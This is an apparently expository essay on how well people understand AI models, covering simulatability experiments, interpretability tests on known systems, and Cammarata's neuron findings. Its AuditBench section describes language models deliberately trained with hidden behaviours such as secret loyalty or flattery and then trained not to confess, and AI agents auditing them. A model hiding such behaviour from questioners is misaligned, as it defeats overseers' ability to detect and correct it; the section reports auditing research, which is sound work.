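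Without explanations, participants correctly predicted the review model's output 63% of the time and the income model's output 71% of the time. LIME raised accuracy on the income model by 11 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 2 to 20). The prototype method raised accuracy in the counterfactual tests by 9.5 points (roughly 1 to 18). Hase and Bansal found no other clear improvement, and the combined explanations raised accuracy on the income model by only 0.3 points.

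Even the two successes could be due to chance. Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons, grouping the same answers once by model and once by type of test. If no explanation had any effect, about one of the 20 would still look significant at the usual 5% level. But the intervals are so wide that some of the other methods could have helped by several points without a significant result.

In one of their failures, the review model judged a review positive that described a film as "bittersweet", and Anchor gave the presence of that word as its rule. The altered review used "teary" instead, among other changes. The rule applies only when "bittersweet" is present, so it could not help anybody predict that the model would now judge the review negative. After seeing explanations of various kinds, only 7 of 13 participants got this case right.

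Participants also rated how well each explanation showed them why the model "thought what it did". They gave the combined explanations some of the highest ratings, although these did not clearly help. Hase and Bansal did not find that participants who rated an explanation highly were more likely to predict the altered case correctly, though they could not rule out a small connection. A developer who chooses between explanations by asking users which they prefer may well choose one that doesn't help them.

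### Seeing inside a model and missing its mistakes

The explanations in those tests were all simplifications of models too complicated to read. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) gave people a model simple enough to show in full. It estimated the price of flats in New York by multiplying features such as floor area by fixed amounts and adding up the results. Anyone shown those amounts had the complete mechanism and could work out any prediction with a calculator.

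The researchers ran four experiments with 3,800 participants. In the first, they divided 1,250 people into five groups. Four groups saw a model with either two features or eight, and saw either how it worked or only its predictions. The fifth group had no model. For each of 12 flats, participants with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. These participants all saw the same predictions for the first ten flats, so only how the model was presented differed.

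People who could see inside the two-feature model predicted it better than the others did. But when estimating prices, they followed it no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions followed that model. They should have followed it more closely on ordinary flats, where the model was more accurate than they were.

The last two flats had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so three bathrooms added $1.05 million to the price of a made-up one-bedroom flat. People who could see inside the model had the information they needed to spot the problem, yet they stayed closer to its inflated price than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, had the same result.

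The harm from transparency was real but small. The published test statistics imply that it accounted for about 1% of the variation in how far people departed from the inflated price in the first experiment, and about 3% in the second. By the same calculation, the advantage of seeing the two-feature model accounted for about 13% of the variation in how well people predicted it. Having any model also misled people on these flats, as those with one gave higher estimates on average than those without.

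Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people were so busy with the numbers that they didn't notice when a flat was unusual. In a later experiment, they told some participants that a flat was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing inside the model essentially disappeared. Participants who could see inside it also corrected its mistakes better when they had to estimate every price before learning anything about the model. Both remedies are useful for oversight, but the first requires somebody to know which cases are unusual, and the researchers knew only because they had chosen the flats.

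A person can therefore have a full mechanistic explanation of a system, use it to predict the system's outputs, including its mistakes, and still not notice when the system is wrong. To notice, they have to compare the output with something else, such as their own estimate of what a one-bedroom flat is worth.

### Guessing what a language model can do

People rarely get an explanation of the language models they use. They try a model on a few things and decide from its answers what else to trust it with. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call the way people make this judgement the "human generalisation function" in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*

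In an online survey, each participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then change the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such examples, with questions from 79 kinds of task, including economics, law and logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, participants didn't change their estimate, so the researchers increasingly chose pairs that seemed likely to prompt a change.

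Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model called BERT to predict whether people would change their estimates. It scored 0.81, where guessing would score 0.5, so the changes followed a pattern. BERT's predictions suggest that people revise their estimates more often after a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%). People who see a model get an easy question wrong also doubt it on hard ones, but they learn little from a right answer to an easy question.

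This way of reasoning works well for people, whose abilities tend to come in a familiar order, but it can fail badly for language models. Llama-2 70B, a model released in 2023, correctly calculated an economic quantity and then failed at basic arithmetic. It also kept track of which footballer was playing where in one puzzle but not in another with nearly the same wording. In both cases, participants who saw the right answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

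A more capable model can even give worse results when people choose what to use it for. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and its owner realises this and uses it for nothing else. All its answers are correct. A second model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is easier. Its owner reasonably assumes that it can do all three and uses it equally for each, so a third of its answers are wrong.

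To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's expectations matched each model's answers. If *b* is the confidence people would have in an answer, and *y* is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, the score for one question is

*yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*).

People earn points for being confident about a model's right answers and doubtful about its wrong ones. The number *α* sets how much the wrong answers count relative to the right ones. When *α* is 1, both count equally, which suits somebody who will use a model if they think it more likely right than wrong. When *α* is 99, the score suits somebody who wants to be 99% sure. The researchers divided each model's total by the highest possible total.

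When *α*, the weight given to mistakes, was 1, GPT-4 scored 0.569, the best of eight models. When *α* was 99, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, and Alpaca, a much weaker model, came first with 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

The survey is weak evidence that people misjudge capable language models more than others, though it is better evidence that they misjudge language models in general. Because the scoring puts so much weight on wrong answers, a score of 0.379 or 0.392 means people would have been a little over 60% confident in the answers the model got wrong. This is worrying for both models, but the difference between them is tiny. The scores also come from only 500 pairs of questions and use BERT's estimates of people's confidence, not the confidence of people who had tried each model. Finally,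 dividing by the highest possible total removes most of the effect of how often a model is wrong, so GPT-4 could come last and still do less harm than Alpaca because it makes fewer mistakes.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Everyone in these experiments had little time and, usually, little expertise. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, worked with four chess grandmasters and AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself and plays chess better than any of the four. They searched AlphaZero's activations for patterns that might correspond to chess ideas unknown to human players. They kept only the ideas they could teach, which they checked by training another network on examples.

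They then tried to teach some of these ideas to the grandmasters. The players first solved chess puzzles without help, then studied puzzles alongside AlphaZero's moves, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same ideas. On average, the four players solved 24% of the puzzles before and 46% afterwards. Their individual scores rose from 0 to 42%, from 33 to 58%, from 25 to 42% and from 38 to 44%.

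The percentages are consistent with tests of 12 puzzles for three players and 16 for the fourth, which would mean the fourth player improved by one puzzle. With so few players and puzzles, practice or luck could account for part of the gain. But all four improved, and one went from no correct answers to nearly half. The players have spent their lives studying chess, so even a modest gain from a short lesson is impressive.

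It is less clear what the grandmasters learned. A correct answer was the move AlphaZero would choose, so the puzzles are another test of prediction. A grandmaster might choose that move for a different reason from AlphaZero's. The researchers could not easily rule this out by asking him to explain the idea, because they had found it as a pattern of numbers and had no authoritative explanation in words to compare with his. The lesson failed to convey at least one of the ideas, and the players still missed more than half of the puzzles afterward. In Hills's terms, they showed that they could reach some of the right conclusions in similar cases, but not that they could give the right reasons.

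The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), claims the study shows that machine-guided teaching is possible "at the highest human level". That is fair if it means only that such teaching can work. The researchers kept only ideas that they could teach to another network, so the grandmasters' success shows little about how much of AlphaZero's remaining knowledge people could learn.

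### Newer models, specialists and stronger systems

People in these experiments judged a random forest, small networks, a formula for house prices and language models no newer than GPT-4, so the exact percentages don't apply to the systems of 2026. Vafa and colleagues expected people's guesses to change as they became more familiar with language models, and many people have now used them for years. Newer models also make fewer of the blunders that misled the participants. People may predict the remaining mistakes better or worse, depending on whether they are the kind people expect. The tendency to overrate one's understanding is more likely to persist, because much earlier studies found it with zips and can openers.

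More recent research often concerns explanations that language models give for their own answers. People can use these to predict a model's answers whether or not they match what goes on inside it. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* cites Limpijankit and colleagues (2025), who found that explanations help more with tasks that depend on skill than with those that depend on knowledge. This makes sense because a model's explanation of how it solved one equation can help people predict how it will solve the next, but its explanation of why it named one river as the longest in France doesn't help much in predicting which other rivers it knows.

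Tests with people are slow and expensive, so researchers sometimes use another language model in place of a person. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that this substitute can predict the explained model's answer without using the explanation if it would have answered the question the same way itself. A high score then reflects the similarity between the two models and provides no evidence that a person would have learned anything.

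These experiments don't settle how well specialists understand the systems they build, since a student who spends 40 minutes with a model can't do what a researcher can do in six months with access to the weights. Still, experts can also overestimate their understanding. Chromik and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists and machine-learning engineers took the pictures produced by explanation tools at face value and failed to use them to find problems in the data or the model. Overseers who get their information from AI systems may be at particular risk of this, since *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people partly believe they know whatever they can easily look up or ask an AI.

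An explanation can be incomplete without being an illusion. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, argues that scientific explanations are always incomplete, and that scientists avoid fooling themselves by treating them as provisional and trying to refute them. He recommends preregistration, which means publishing a prediction before collecting the data. A researcher who claims to understand the adding network could write down how each of 50 changes to its neurons will affect its answers before making the changes. That would test a specialist's understanding much better than a rating scale or a few dozen questions about ordinary inputs.

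Simulatability tests are harder to interpret when a system is much better than people at a task. Researchers can still compare people's predictions with what the system did, but people can't predict all of its answers, any more than a weak chess player can predict all of Kasparov's moves. Their scores will therefore be low, and may be poor evidence of whether they understand the system's aims or weaknesses.

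Tests of whether people catch mistakes are harder still, because the researchers have to know what the mistakes are. They could invent a flat with three bathrooms and one bedroom because they already knew why the model would overprice it. If nobody could check a system's work, they wouldn't know which mistakes to test for. They can imitate this situation by having laypeople oversee a system while experts know the correct answers, but the experiment will only include mistakes that some human was able to find.

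## Tests of interpretability methods on systems whose workings are known

People who explain a trained network usually have no known correct explanation to check theirs against, so they can't tell how much their methods have missed. They can test the methods on a system whose workings somebody already knows. Engineers can design such a system, or researchers can train a particular behaviour into a model. Systems with nothing to find are also useful, because a method that produces a finding anyway is unreliable.

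### A microprocessor studied like a brain

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. A team of enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and used the pictures to simulate all 3,510 of its transistors, which are tiny switches. Jonas and Kording had the simulated chip start three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and treated each game as if it were an animal's behaviour. They had a perfect wiring diagram, a complete recording, and the ability to remove any single part, which no neuroscientist has ever had for a brain of any size.

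They also knew what a good answer would look like, because universities teach it to undergraduates. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out. The part that does arithmetic contains an adder, made of smaller circuits that each add two binary digits and pass on a carry. These circuits are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

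| What Jonas and Kording did | What they found | How it compares with the chip's design |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted transistors by their connections | Several "types" of transistor | The chip has one physical type |
| Removed one transistor at a time | 1,565 made no difference, 1,560 stopped every game, and the rest stopped one or two | No transistor is specialised for a game |
| Compared each transistor's switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few followed brightness closely | The five examples they display have no direct role in setting it |
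| Looked for transistors that switch together | Pairs seemed nearly independent, but large groups did not | Very simple interactions produce this pattern |
| Averaged the activity of each region | Rhythms that resemble brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Used one region's past activity to predict another's | Several influences between regions | Some are real, but the method missed an obvious one in *Pitfall* |
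| Reduced all the activity to six patterns | Patterns that match the chip's clock and its switch between reading and writing memory | Correct, but not very informative |

The removals show how a true finding can mislead. Suppose that a transistor helps to carry into the sixth binary digit of a sum. Removing it will spoil only the sums that need that carry. If *Donkey Kong* does such a sum as it starts and the other two games don't, the removal will stop only *Donkey Kong*. A researcher who labels it the "*Donkey Kong* transistor" can correctly predict how removing it will affect each of the three games, but not how it will affect a fourth.

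Jonas and Kording concluded that their results "stayed well short" of a satisfying understanding. Few of the findings were false, but together they did not explain the processor in terms of instructions, registers and adders. More data would not have helped, since there was no more to collect.

Jonas and Kording describe the experiment as a check on naive use of the methods, and a neuroscientist with a good hypothesis could have done better. They suggest that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation, and that a researcher who already understood binary numbers might have looked for an adder and found one. However, interpretability researchers use methods similar to several of these. Setting a neuron to zero amounts to removing it, and labelling a neuron by the inputs that activate it is much like comparing a transistor's activity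 with the brightness of a pixel.

### A network that adds on a circle

The best-known success concerns a network that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. On a twelve-hour clock, 8 + 6 is 2. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, used a clock with 113 hours. Their main network, a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons, received two numbers *a* and *b* between 0 and 112 and had to output the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

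Nanda and colleagues worked out how a network does modular addition. Nobody built a method into the network, but people know what a good solution could look like and can check the network on every input.

1. It represents *a* and *b* as angles on a circle, *wa* and *wb*, by means of their sines and cosines. Here *w* = 2π*k*/113, and the frequency *k* is the number of times the numbers from 0 to 113 go round the circle.
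2. It combines the two angles using identities from school trigonometry, such as cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*.
3. It gives each possible answer *c* a score of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is 1, the highest possible value, when *c* is correct.
4. It adds up the scores from five frequencies and outputs the answer with the highest total.

A full turn of the circle returns to the start, so the network never has to subtract 113. For 70 + 60, the correct answer is 17. A single frequency would barely distinguish it from some wrong answers. At *k* = 14, for example, 17 scores 1 and 25 scores 0.998. The network also uses frequencies 35, 41, 42 and 52, and if all five count equally, 17 scores 5 and 25 scores only about 1.4.

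Some of the evidence for this account comes from examining the network's activations and weights. The activations rise and fall regularly as *a* and *b* increase. The weights from the neurons to the outputs consist almost entirely of sines and cosines at the five frequencies. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency.

Interventions provide better evidence. When the researchers removed any of the five frequencies from the outputs, the network's error rose sharply. When they removed everything else, its error fell by 70%, so what the explanation leaves out was noise. When they replaced the activations of the 433 neurons with the values their formula gives, the error rose by 3% and accuracy did not change.

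The explanation also accounted for grokking, a delayed jump in accuracy that it wasn't designed to explain. Early in training, the network memorised its training pairs and failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the others rose steeply to nearly 100%. Nanda and colleagues measured how much the network relied on its five frequencies throughout training, and found that it had built up the circular method gradually between passes 1,400 and 9,400. The jump came later, while training was removing the memorised answers. However, they could not have predicted when the jump would come.

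*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), a follow-up, calls the algorithm "completely understandable". That is true of the algorithm, but the network only approximates it. The formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the outputs, and 79 neurons do not fit well.

Some similar networks add in the same way. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same trigonometric method in a network of a quite different design, and confirms by intervention that the network depends on it. But there is more than one way to add on a circle. For example, the direction from the center to the midpoint between two points on a circle also depends on the sum of their angles, although the midpoint has no direction when the points are exactly opposite each other.

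*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reports that networks very like the original tend to learn a different algorithm, called Pizza, instead of the original's Clock. As the researchers varied the networks' width and the strength of their attention, the networks switched abruptly from one algorithm to the other. They often ran several imperfect copies of Pizza in parallel. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza are versions of one more abstract algorithm. The two papers can both be right, because algorithms can share an outline but differ in their details. The outline is enough to predict a network's answers, but predicting the effect of removing a neuron requires the details, which may differ even between similar networks.

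### Smaller networks that nobody can explain

The modular addition network has more than 200,000 weights. The trained networks in *AlgZoo*, a collection that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released in January 2026, have between 8 and 1,408 weights, but ARC finds all but the smallest hard to explain. The networks it has studied longest take in a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second largest.

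The simplest of these networks has two neurons and ten weights, and takes two numbers as input. ARC used what it learned from the trained network to build a perfect version by hand, in which every weight is 1 or −1. If the first number is 3, the neurons' activations are 3 and 0. If the second number is 5, the first neuron then computes −3 + 0 + 5 = 2, and the second computes 3 − 0 − 5 = −2, which becomes 0 because activations cannot be negative. The output for the first position is 2 − 0 = 2, and the output for the second is 0 − 2 = −2. The first output is larger, so the network correctly picks the first number, 3, as the second largest.

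The trained version makes a mistake on about one in 13,000 pairs, and ARC can derive this rate from the weights. In some cases, the network in effect multiplies the two numbers by slightly different amounts before comparing them. The amounts agree to about one part in 2,048, so the network gets the comparison wrong only when the numbers are almost equal, which happens for about 1 in 2π × 2,048 pairs.

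ARC judges an explanation by how much coincidence it leaves unexplained, measured in bits. A fact with a one in two chance of being true by luck counts as one bit, and a match to one part in 2,048 counts as 11. The explanation of the ten-weight network relies on about 40 bits of such facts. ARC calls an explanation complete when this total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that training needed to produce the network, and thinks 40 is plausibly about right for this one. It is less sure that its explanation of the 32-weight network, which handles three numbers with 98.5% accuracy, is complete.

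The next network it studied closely has 16 neurons and 432 weights, and finds the second largest of ten numbers 95.3% of the time. The researchers worked out what five of the neurons do. One tracks the largest number seen before the latest one, and another computes how far the latest number exceeds that. They extended this idea to build a network by hand that gets 99% right. But the hand-built network has 22 neurons, and they could not match most of the trained network's neurons to it, so they still do not know how the trained network does the task. They also cannot derive its accuracy from its weights as efficiently as they could estimate it by testing.

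The number of weights is therefore a poor guide to how hard a network is to explain. The modular addition network is large but so regular that one formula describes hundreds of its neurons. The comparison is also a little unfair to ARC, which sets a stricter standard. Nanda and colleagues accepted a close approximation and did not have to calculate how the remaining error affects the network's accuracy.

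### Features in a network that has learned nothing

Larger networks need automated tools. One of the most widely used is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a longer list of numbers, called features, with only a few active at once. Researchers hope each feature will stand for one idea. Nobody can read tens of thousands of features, so researchers use a language model to label each one from passages of text that activate it. To test a label, they give the language model the label and passages with certain words marked, and it judges whether those words activate the feature.

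Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked whether high scores on this test show that a model has learned anything. They replaced the weights of language models, the largest with 6.9 billion, with random numbers of similar size, which erased everything the models had learned. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the original and randomized models. In many cases, especially with the larger models, the labels scored about equally well on both.

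A random network still processes the word "Paris" the same way whenever it starts a passage, so a feature can be active on "Paris" and nothing else. The label "the word Paris" is then correct and will score well. When the researchers fed in fresh random numbers each time a word appeared, the scores fell almost to chance, as they should.

The features themselves did differ. In the trained models, features in later layers tended to be active on a wider variety of words, which suggests they represent more abstract ideas. In the scrambled models, features at every depth were mostly active on only one or a few words. The usual scores don't reflect this difference because they measure whether a feature's label is accurate, not whether the feature is interesting.

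Heap and colleagues leave open the possibility that sparse autoencoders find something real in trained models. They cite earlier work in which the scores did separate trained from random models with a single layer, and in which autoencoders recovered much more from chess-playing models after training than before. Their result limits what the scores can show on their own. If a laboratory reports that it has accurately labelled 90% of a model's features, the figure shows that those features are legible, but it isn't evidence about what the model has learned until someone reports the result of the same test on a scrambled copy.

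### Tens of thousands of explanations for one network

Researchers can run a method on a random network to test whether the method finds things that aren't there. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether an explanation that looks correct is the only one that does. They used networks small enough for a computer to list every candidate explanation.

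Their first example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, a function of two inputs that gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. XOR can be built from simpler steps in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first is 1, then whether only the second is, and output 1 if either is true. Both methods always give the same result but produce different intermediate values, so an explanation has to specify which method the network uses and which neurons carry it out.

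Researchers usually search for explanations in one of two ways, and Méloux and colleagues tried both. The first is to look for a circuit, a part of the network that can do the whole job alone, and then work out what each of its neurons computes. The team found 85 perfect circuits and an average of about 536 consistent interpretations of each, or 45,543 explanations in total. The second is to start with an algorithm and look for neurons that behave like its intermediate steps. To test a match, a researcher copies a neuron's activation from one run into another and checks whether the output changes exactly as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tested only two algorithms this way and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

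As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 by the first method and from 8 to 3,700 by the second. No network had exactly one explanation by the first method, and fewer than 2% did by the second.

These totals exaggerate the disagreement. Two explanations count as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, but a network can contain two working copies of it, and then both explanations are partly right. A circuit that can compute the function alone may also contribute little when the whole network is running. And XOR has only four possible inputs, so an explanation has few cases to match. When the researchers trained a network on several functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions. A large language model does vastly more tasks but is also vastly bigger, and nobody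 knows which difference would affect the number of explanations more.

Even so, the result makes it hard to speak of "the explanation" of what a network does. The phrase implies that there is only one, and that a researcher whose explanation passes every test has found it, but in these experiments thousands of explanations passed every test. This is a serious problem on a factive account of understanding, because when two explanations truly conflict, at most one can be right, and a perfect score doesn't show which. Choosing the simplest doesn't solve the problem. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation, and it would be odd to reject an algorithm because it needs one more neuron than another.

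They suggest two responses. One is to demand more of an explanation, for instance that it account for every part of the network and justify whatever it leaves out. The other is to accept several explanations as long as each predicts what the network does and lets people control it, much as physicists use two formulations of mechanics that describe the world differently but predict the same results. The second response is reasonable if the explanations agree on every case people care about, but risky if they agree only on the cases tested so far. If two explanations of a loan network fit every test but only one involves the employer field, the bank needs to know whether that field affects decisions, because a fraudster could exploit it if it does.

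### Searching for a planted behaviour

Finding a hidden behaviour in a network doesn't require a complete explanation of the network. Researchers can test how well investigators do this with a blind audit, in which they train an unwanted behaviour into a model and ask investigators who don't know the behaviour to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a standard test with 56 models. Each has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a particular country.

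The models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model. The researchers planted the behaviour in half of them by training on conversations that demonstrate it, and in the other half by training on invented documents that describe it. The second method was inspired by Marks and colleagues' 2025 work. Many of the models then confessed when asked directly, so the researchers trained them not to, using a milder method on some and a stronger one on others.

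The investigator was an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each tool.

| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
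|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many plain texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many messages that the model wrote as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Many answers with an opening chosen for the model | 51.6% |
| Summaries and transcripts from an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| A change to the model's activations meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't require access to the model's internals. They take the model out of its usual role, in which it has learned to keep quiet. They helped only when a second AI wrote many varied prompts at once. When the agent had to use the same techniques one prompt at a time, it did no better than with chat alone.

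Tools that use the model's internals added much less. On the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, the five internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations. With the stronger training against confession, tools that helped on easier models often made the agent do worse. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any kind of model. The most useful internal tools were a network that describes activations in words and a method that pushes activations towards those of a model that is confessing.

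These results depend partly on the agent using the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping, because the agent rarely used it, could not pick out the relevant parts, or failed to turn them into a guess. An experienced person with several weeks, or a stronger AI, might get more out of the same tools. The results do show that giving an investigator internal evidence isn't enough, much as people who could see inside a pricing model still missed its mistakes.

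The scoring is also generous. An agent gets ten guesses per model, and every model in the set has a planted behaviour. An agent that always makes ten guesses would report ten false positives on a model with no planted behaviour, and these success rates do not measure such errors.

### From planted answers to unplanted ones

Failure on a known system is often easier to interpret than success. If a method can't find an adder in a 3,510-transistor chip, even with perfect data, its users need a good reason to think it would do better on a brain or a large network. If it succeeds, they still have to ask how closely the planted answer resembles what they're looking for.

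In AuditBench, the agent's success depended on how the models had been trained, even when their behaviours were the same. With the best tool, the agent identified 86.6% of the behaviours in the easiest group of models. The same tool gave little or no advantage on models that had learned those behaviours from conversations and had the stronger training against confession. A behaviour that nobody planted would come from yet another kind of training, so we can't predict a particular success rate for it from these results.

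Researchers can also plant only behaviours they can describe. All 14 behaviours in AuditBench have a short description, which a grader uses to judge whether a guess is right. Nobody planted the method that the modular addition network uses, but Nanda and colleagues could recognise it because mathematicians had worked out the trigonometry long before. An unplanted behaviour may have no short description, or may rely on an idea nobody has named.

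A rough calculation shows what this does to a reassuring audit. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and that an audit would find it 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls to

(0.1 × 0.42) / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) ≈ 4.5%.

A clean audit would be useful reassurance if the audit found behaviours that nobody planted as reliably as it finds planted ones. But if it finds only 10% of unplanted behaviours, a clean result lowers the chance that the model has one from 10% to about 9%. Tests on planted behaviours can measure the detection rate for those behaviours precisely, but they don't show whether the same rate applies to unplanted ones.

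## How much of a large language model has been understood

Researchers disagree widely about how much of an ordinary, full-sized language model they have explained. On 15 October 2026, Cammarata, of the AI company Goodfire, published an essay estimating that about 90% of the units his team had audited in one such model have a single main job. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. The two percentages measure different things, and both may be defensible.

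### Why one neuron seemed to mean several things

Interpretability researchers at first hoped that each neuron would stand for one idea, so that somebody could list what they all mean. But they soon found neurons that seemed to have several unrelated meanings, which they call polysemantic. The most famous, in the 2014 image-recognition network InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

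The usual explanation for neurons that respond to unrelated things was superposition. If a network needs to represent more ideas than it has neurons, it can give each idea a combination of neurons instead of one of its own. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* illustrates this with three neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread", so neuron 1 responds to both cats and chairs. Using pairs lets a network represent many more ideas, since 1,000 neurons make 499,500 pairs. But a cat on a chair activates all three neurons, which also signals bread. A network can therefore share neurons between ideas in this way only if those ideas rarely occur together, and knowing one of a neuron's meanings gives almost no clue to the others.

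If networks work this way, researchers have to untangle the activations before they can label anything. That is the purpose of a sparse autoencoder, which approximates the activations at one point in the model, *x*, by a sum of features:

*x* ≈ *c*₁**f**₁ + *c*₂**f**₂ + … + *c*ₘ**f**ₘ.

Each **f** is a fixed pattern across the neurons, such as "1 and 2 on, 3 off", and each *c* is how strongly that feature is active. The autoencoder is trained to match *x* closely while keeping nearly all the *c*s at zero. In the example, it should find one feature for cats, one for chairs and one for bread.

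In 2023, Anthropic applied the method to a small model with one layer, and many of the features looked clear, but the model's own neurons did not. The median neuron scored 0 on a scale from 0 to 14, meaning that the person rating it could not form any hypothesis about what it did. Researchers then tried the method on large models and were disappointed. Astral Codex Ten reports that a feature labelled "God" might be active on any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or on text with no connection to God. Different teams who mapped the same model got different maps, and using the features for tasks such as lie detection generally worked no better than simpler methods.

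### A neuron for V shapes

Cammarata helped write the 2020 paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous, and now thinks he misread the neuron. He went back to the pictures that activate it, looking for a single shared feature, and noticed that a cat's face and the front of a car seen at an angle both contain a V. The neuron also responds to fox faces, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes suppress it. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that they share the V.

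"V shape" is a better label than "cats and cars" because it also covers the pool table and the train. But Cammarata found it by looking for something the pictures had in common, and people are good at finding such things. Astral Codex Ten's earlier post, *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, quotes a description of a neuron in an image model that responds to cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs. If this is the same neuron, the new label has to account for the legs too. Researchers could test the label on V shapes that resemble neither animals nor vehicles, such as arrowheads and open scissors. If the neuron didn't respond to those, the label would be incomplete.

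Cammarata thinks that most apparently polysemantic neurons acquire their meanings through what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron repeatedly extends what it already detects as training goes on. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". On this account, the ideas a neuron detects are related, if only through a chain of intermediate steps, whereas superposition would group ideas because they are unrelated. If Cammarata is right, researchers can study neurons directly and may not need an autoencoder.

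His best evidence comes from retraining image networks. He had originally found almost no interpretable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. He then retrained it with architectural changes that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn, keeping the network's size and training data the same, and judged 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. He then trained versions that differed in size by a factor of up to 300. Under superposition, the small ones should pack unrelated things together, because they have fewer neurons to spare. Instead, their neurons stood for broader categories, such as many kinds of car, which larger networks divided among several neurons.

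This is a good test because the two theories predict different results. However, Cammarata was judging neurons for a theory he already favoured, and an image classifier has far fewer ideas to represent than a language model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides some support from language models. It found that neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, which means roughly that an explanation using neurons needs no more parts than one using features. That makes neurons a reasonable place to start, but it doesn't show that each neuron has a single meaning.

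### What the 90% counts

The 90% figure comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an openly available model made by Alibaba. A neuron in the model may do one thing when its activation is strongly positive and another when it is strongly negative, so Cammarata counts the two signs separately and calls each a pole. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% have two related jobs. Another 2 to 4% are not yet understood. The model has about 1.6 million neurons with two poles each, so even 2% is about 65,000 poles.

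Counting poles gives a higher figure than counting neurons would. A neuron that responds to ships when its activation is positive and to tax law when it is negative counts as two clean poles, although the two topics are unrelated. If 90% of poles are clean and a neuron's two poles are independent, only about 81% of neurons are clean on both sides.

The figure also depends on how weak an activation can be and still count. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata regards these as related, but someone else might call them separate functions. Counting only strong activations, he estimated that about 97% of the neurons in some small samples he had examined closely are not arbitrary mixtures. He warns against treating any of these numbers as precise.

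Many reports compare the 90% with the 1.7% of neurons that Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret in 2023, but Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the two figures are not directly comparable. The Hindustan Times gives a closer comparison, because Cammarata has also returned to GPT-2 XL, the model he studied in 2023.

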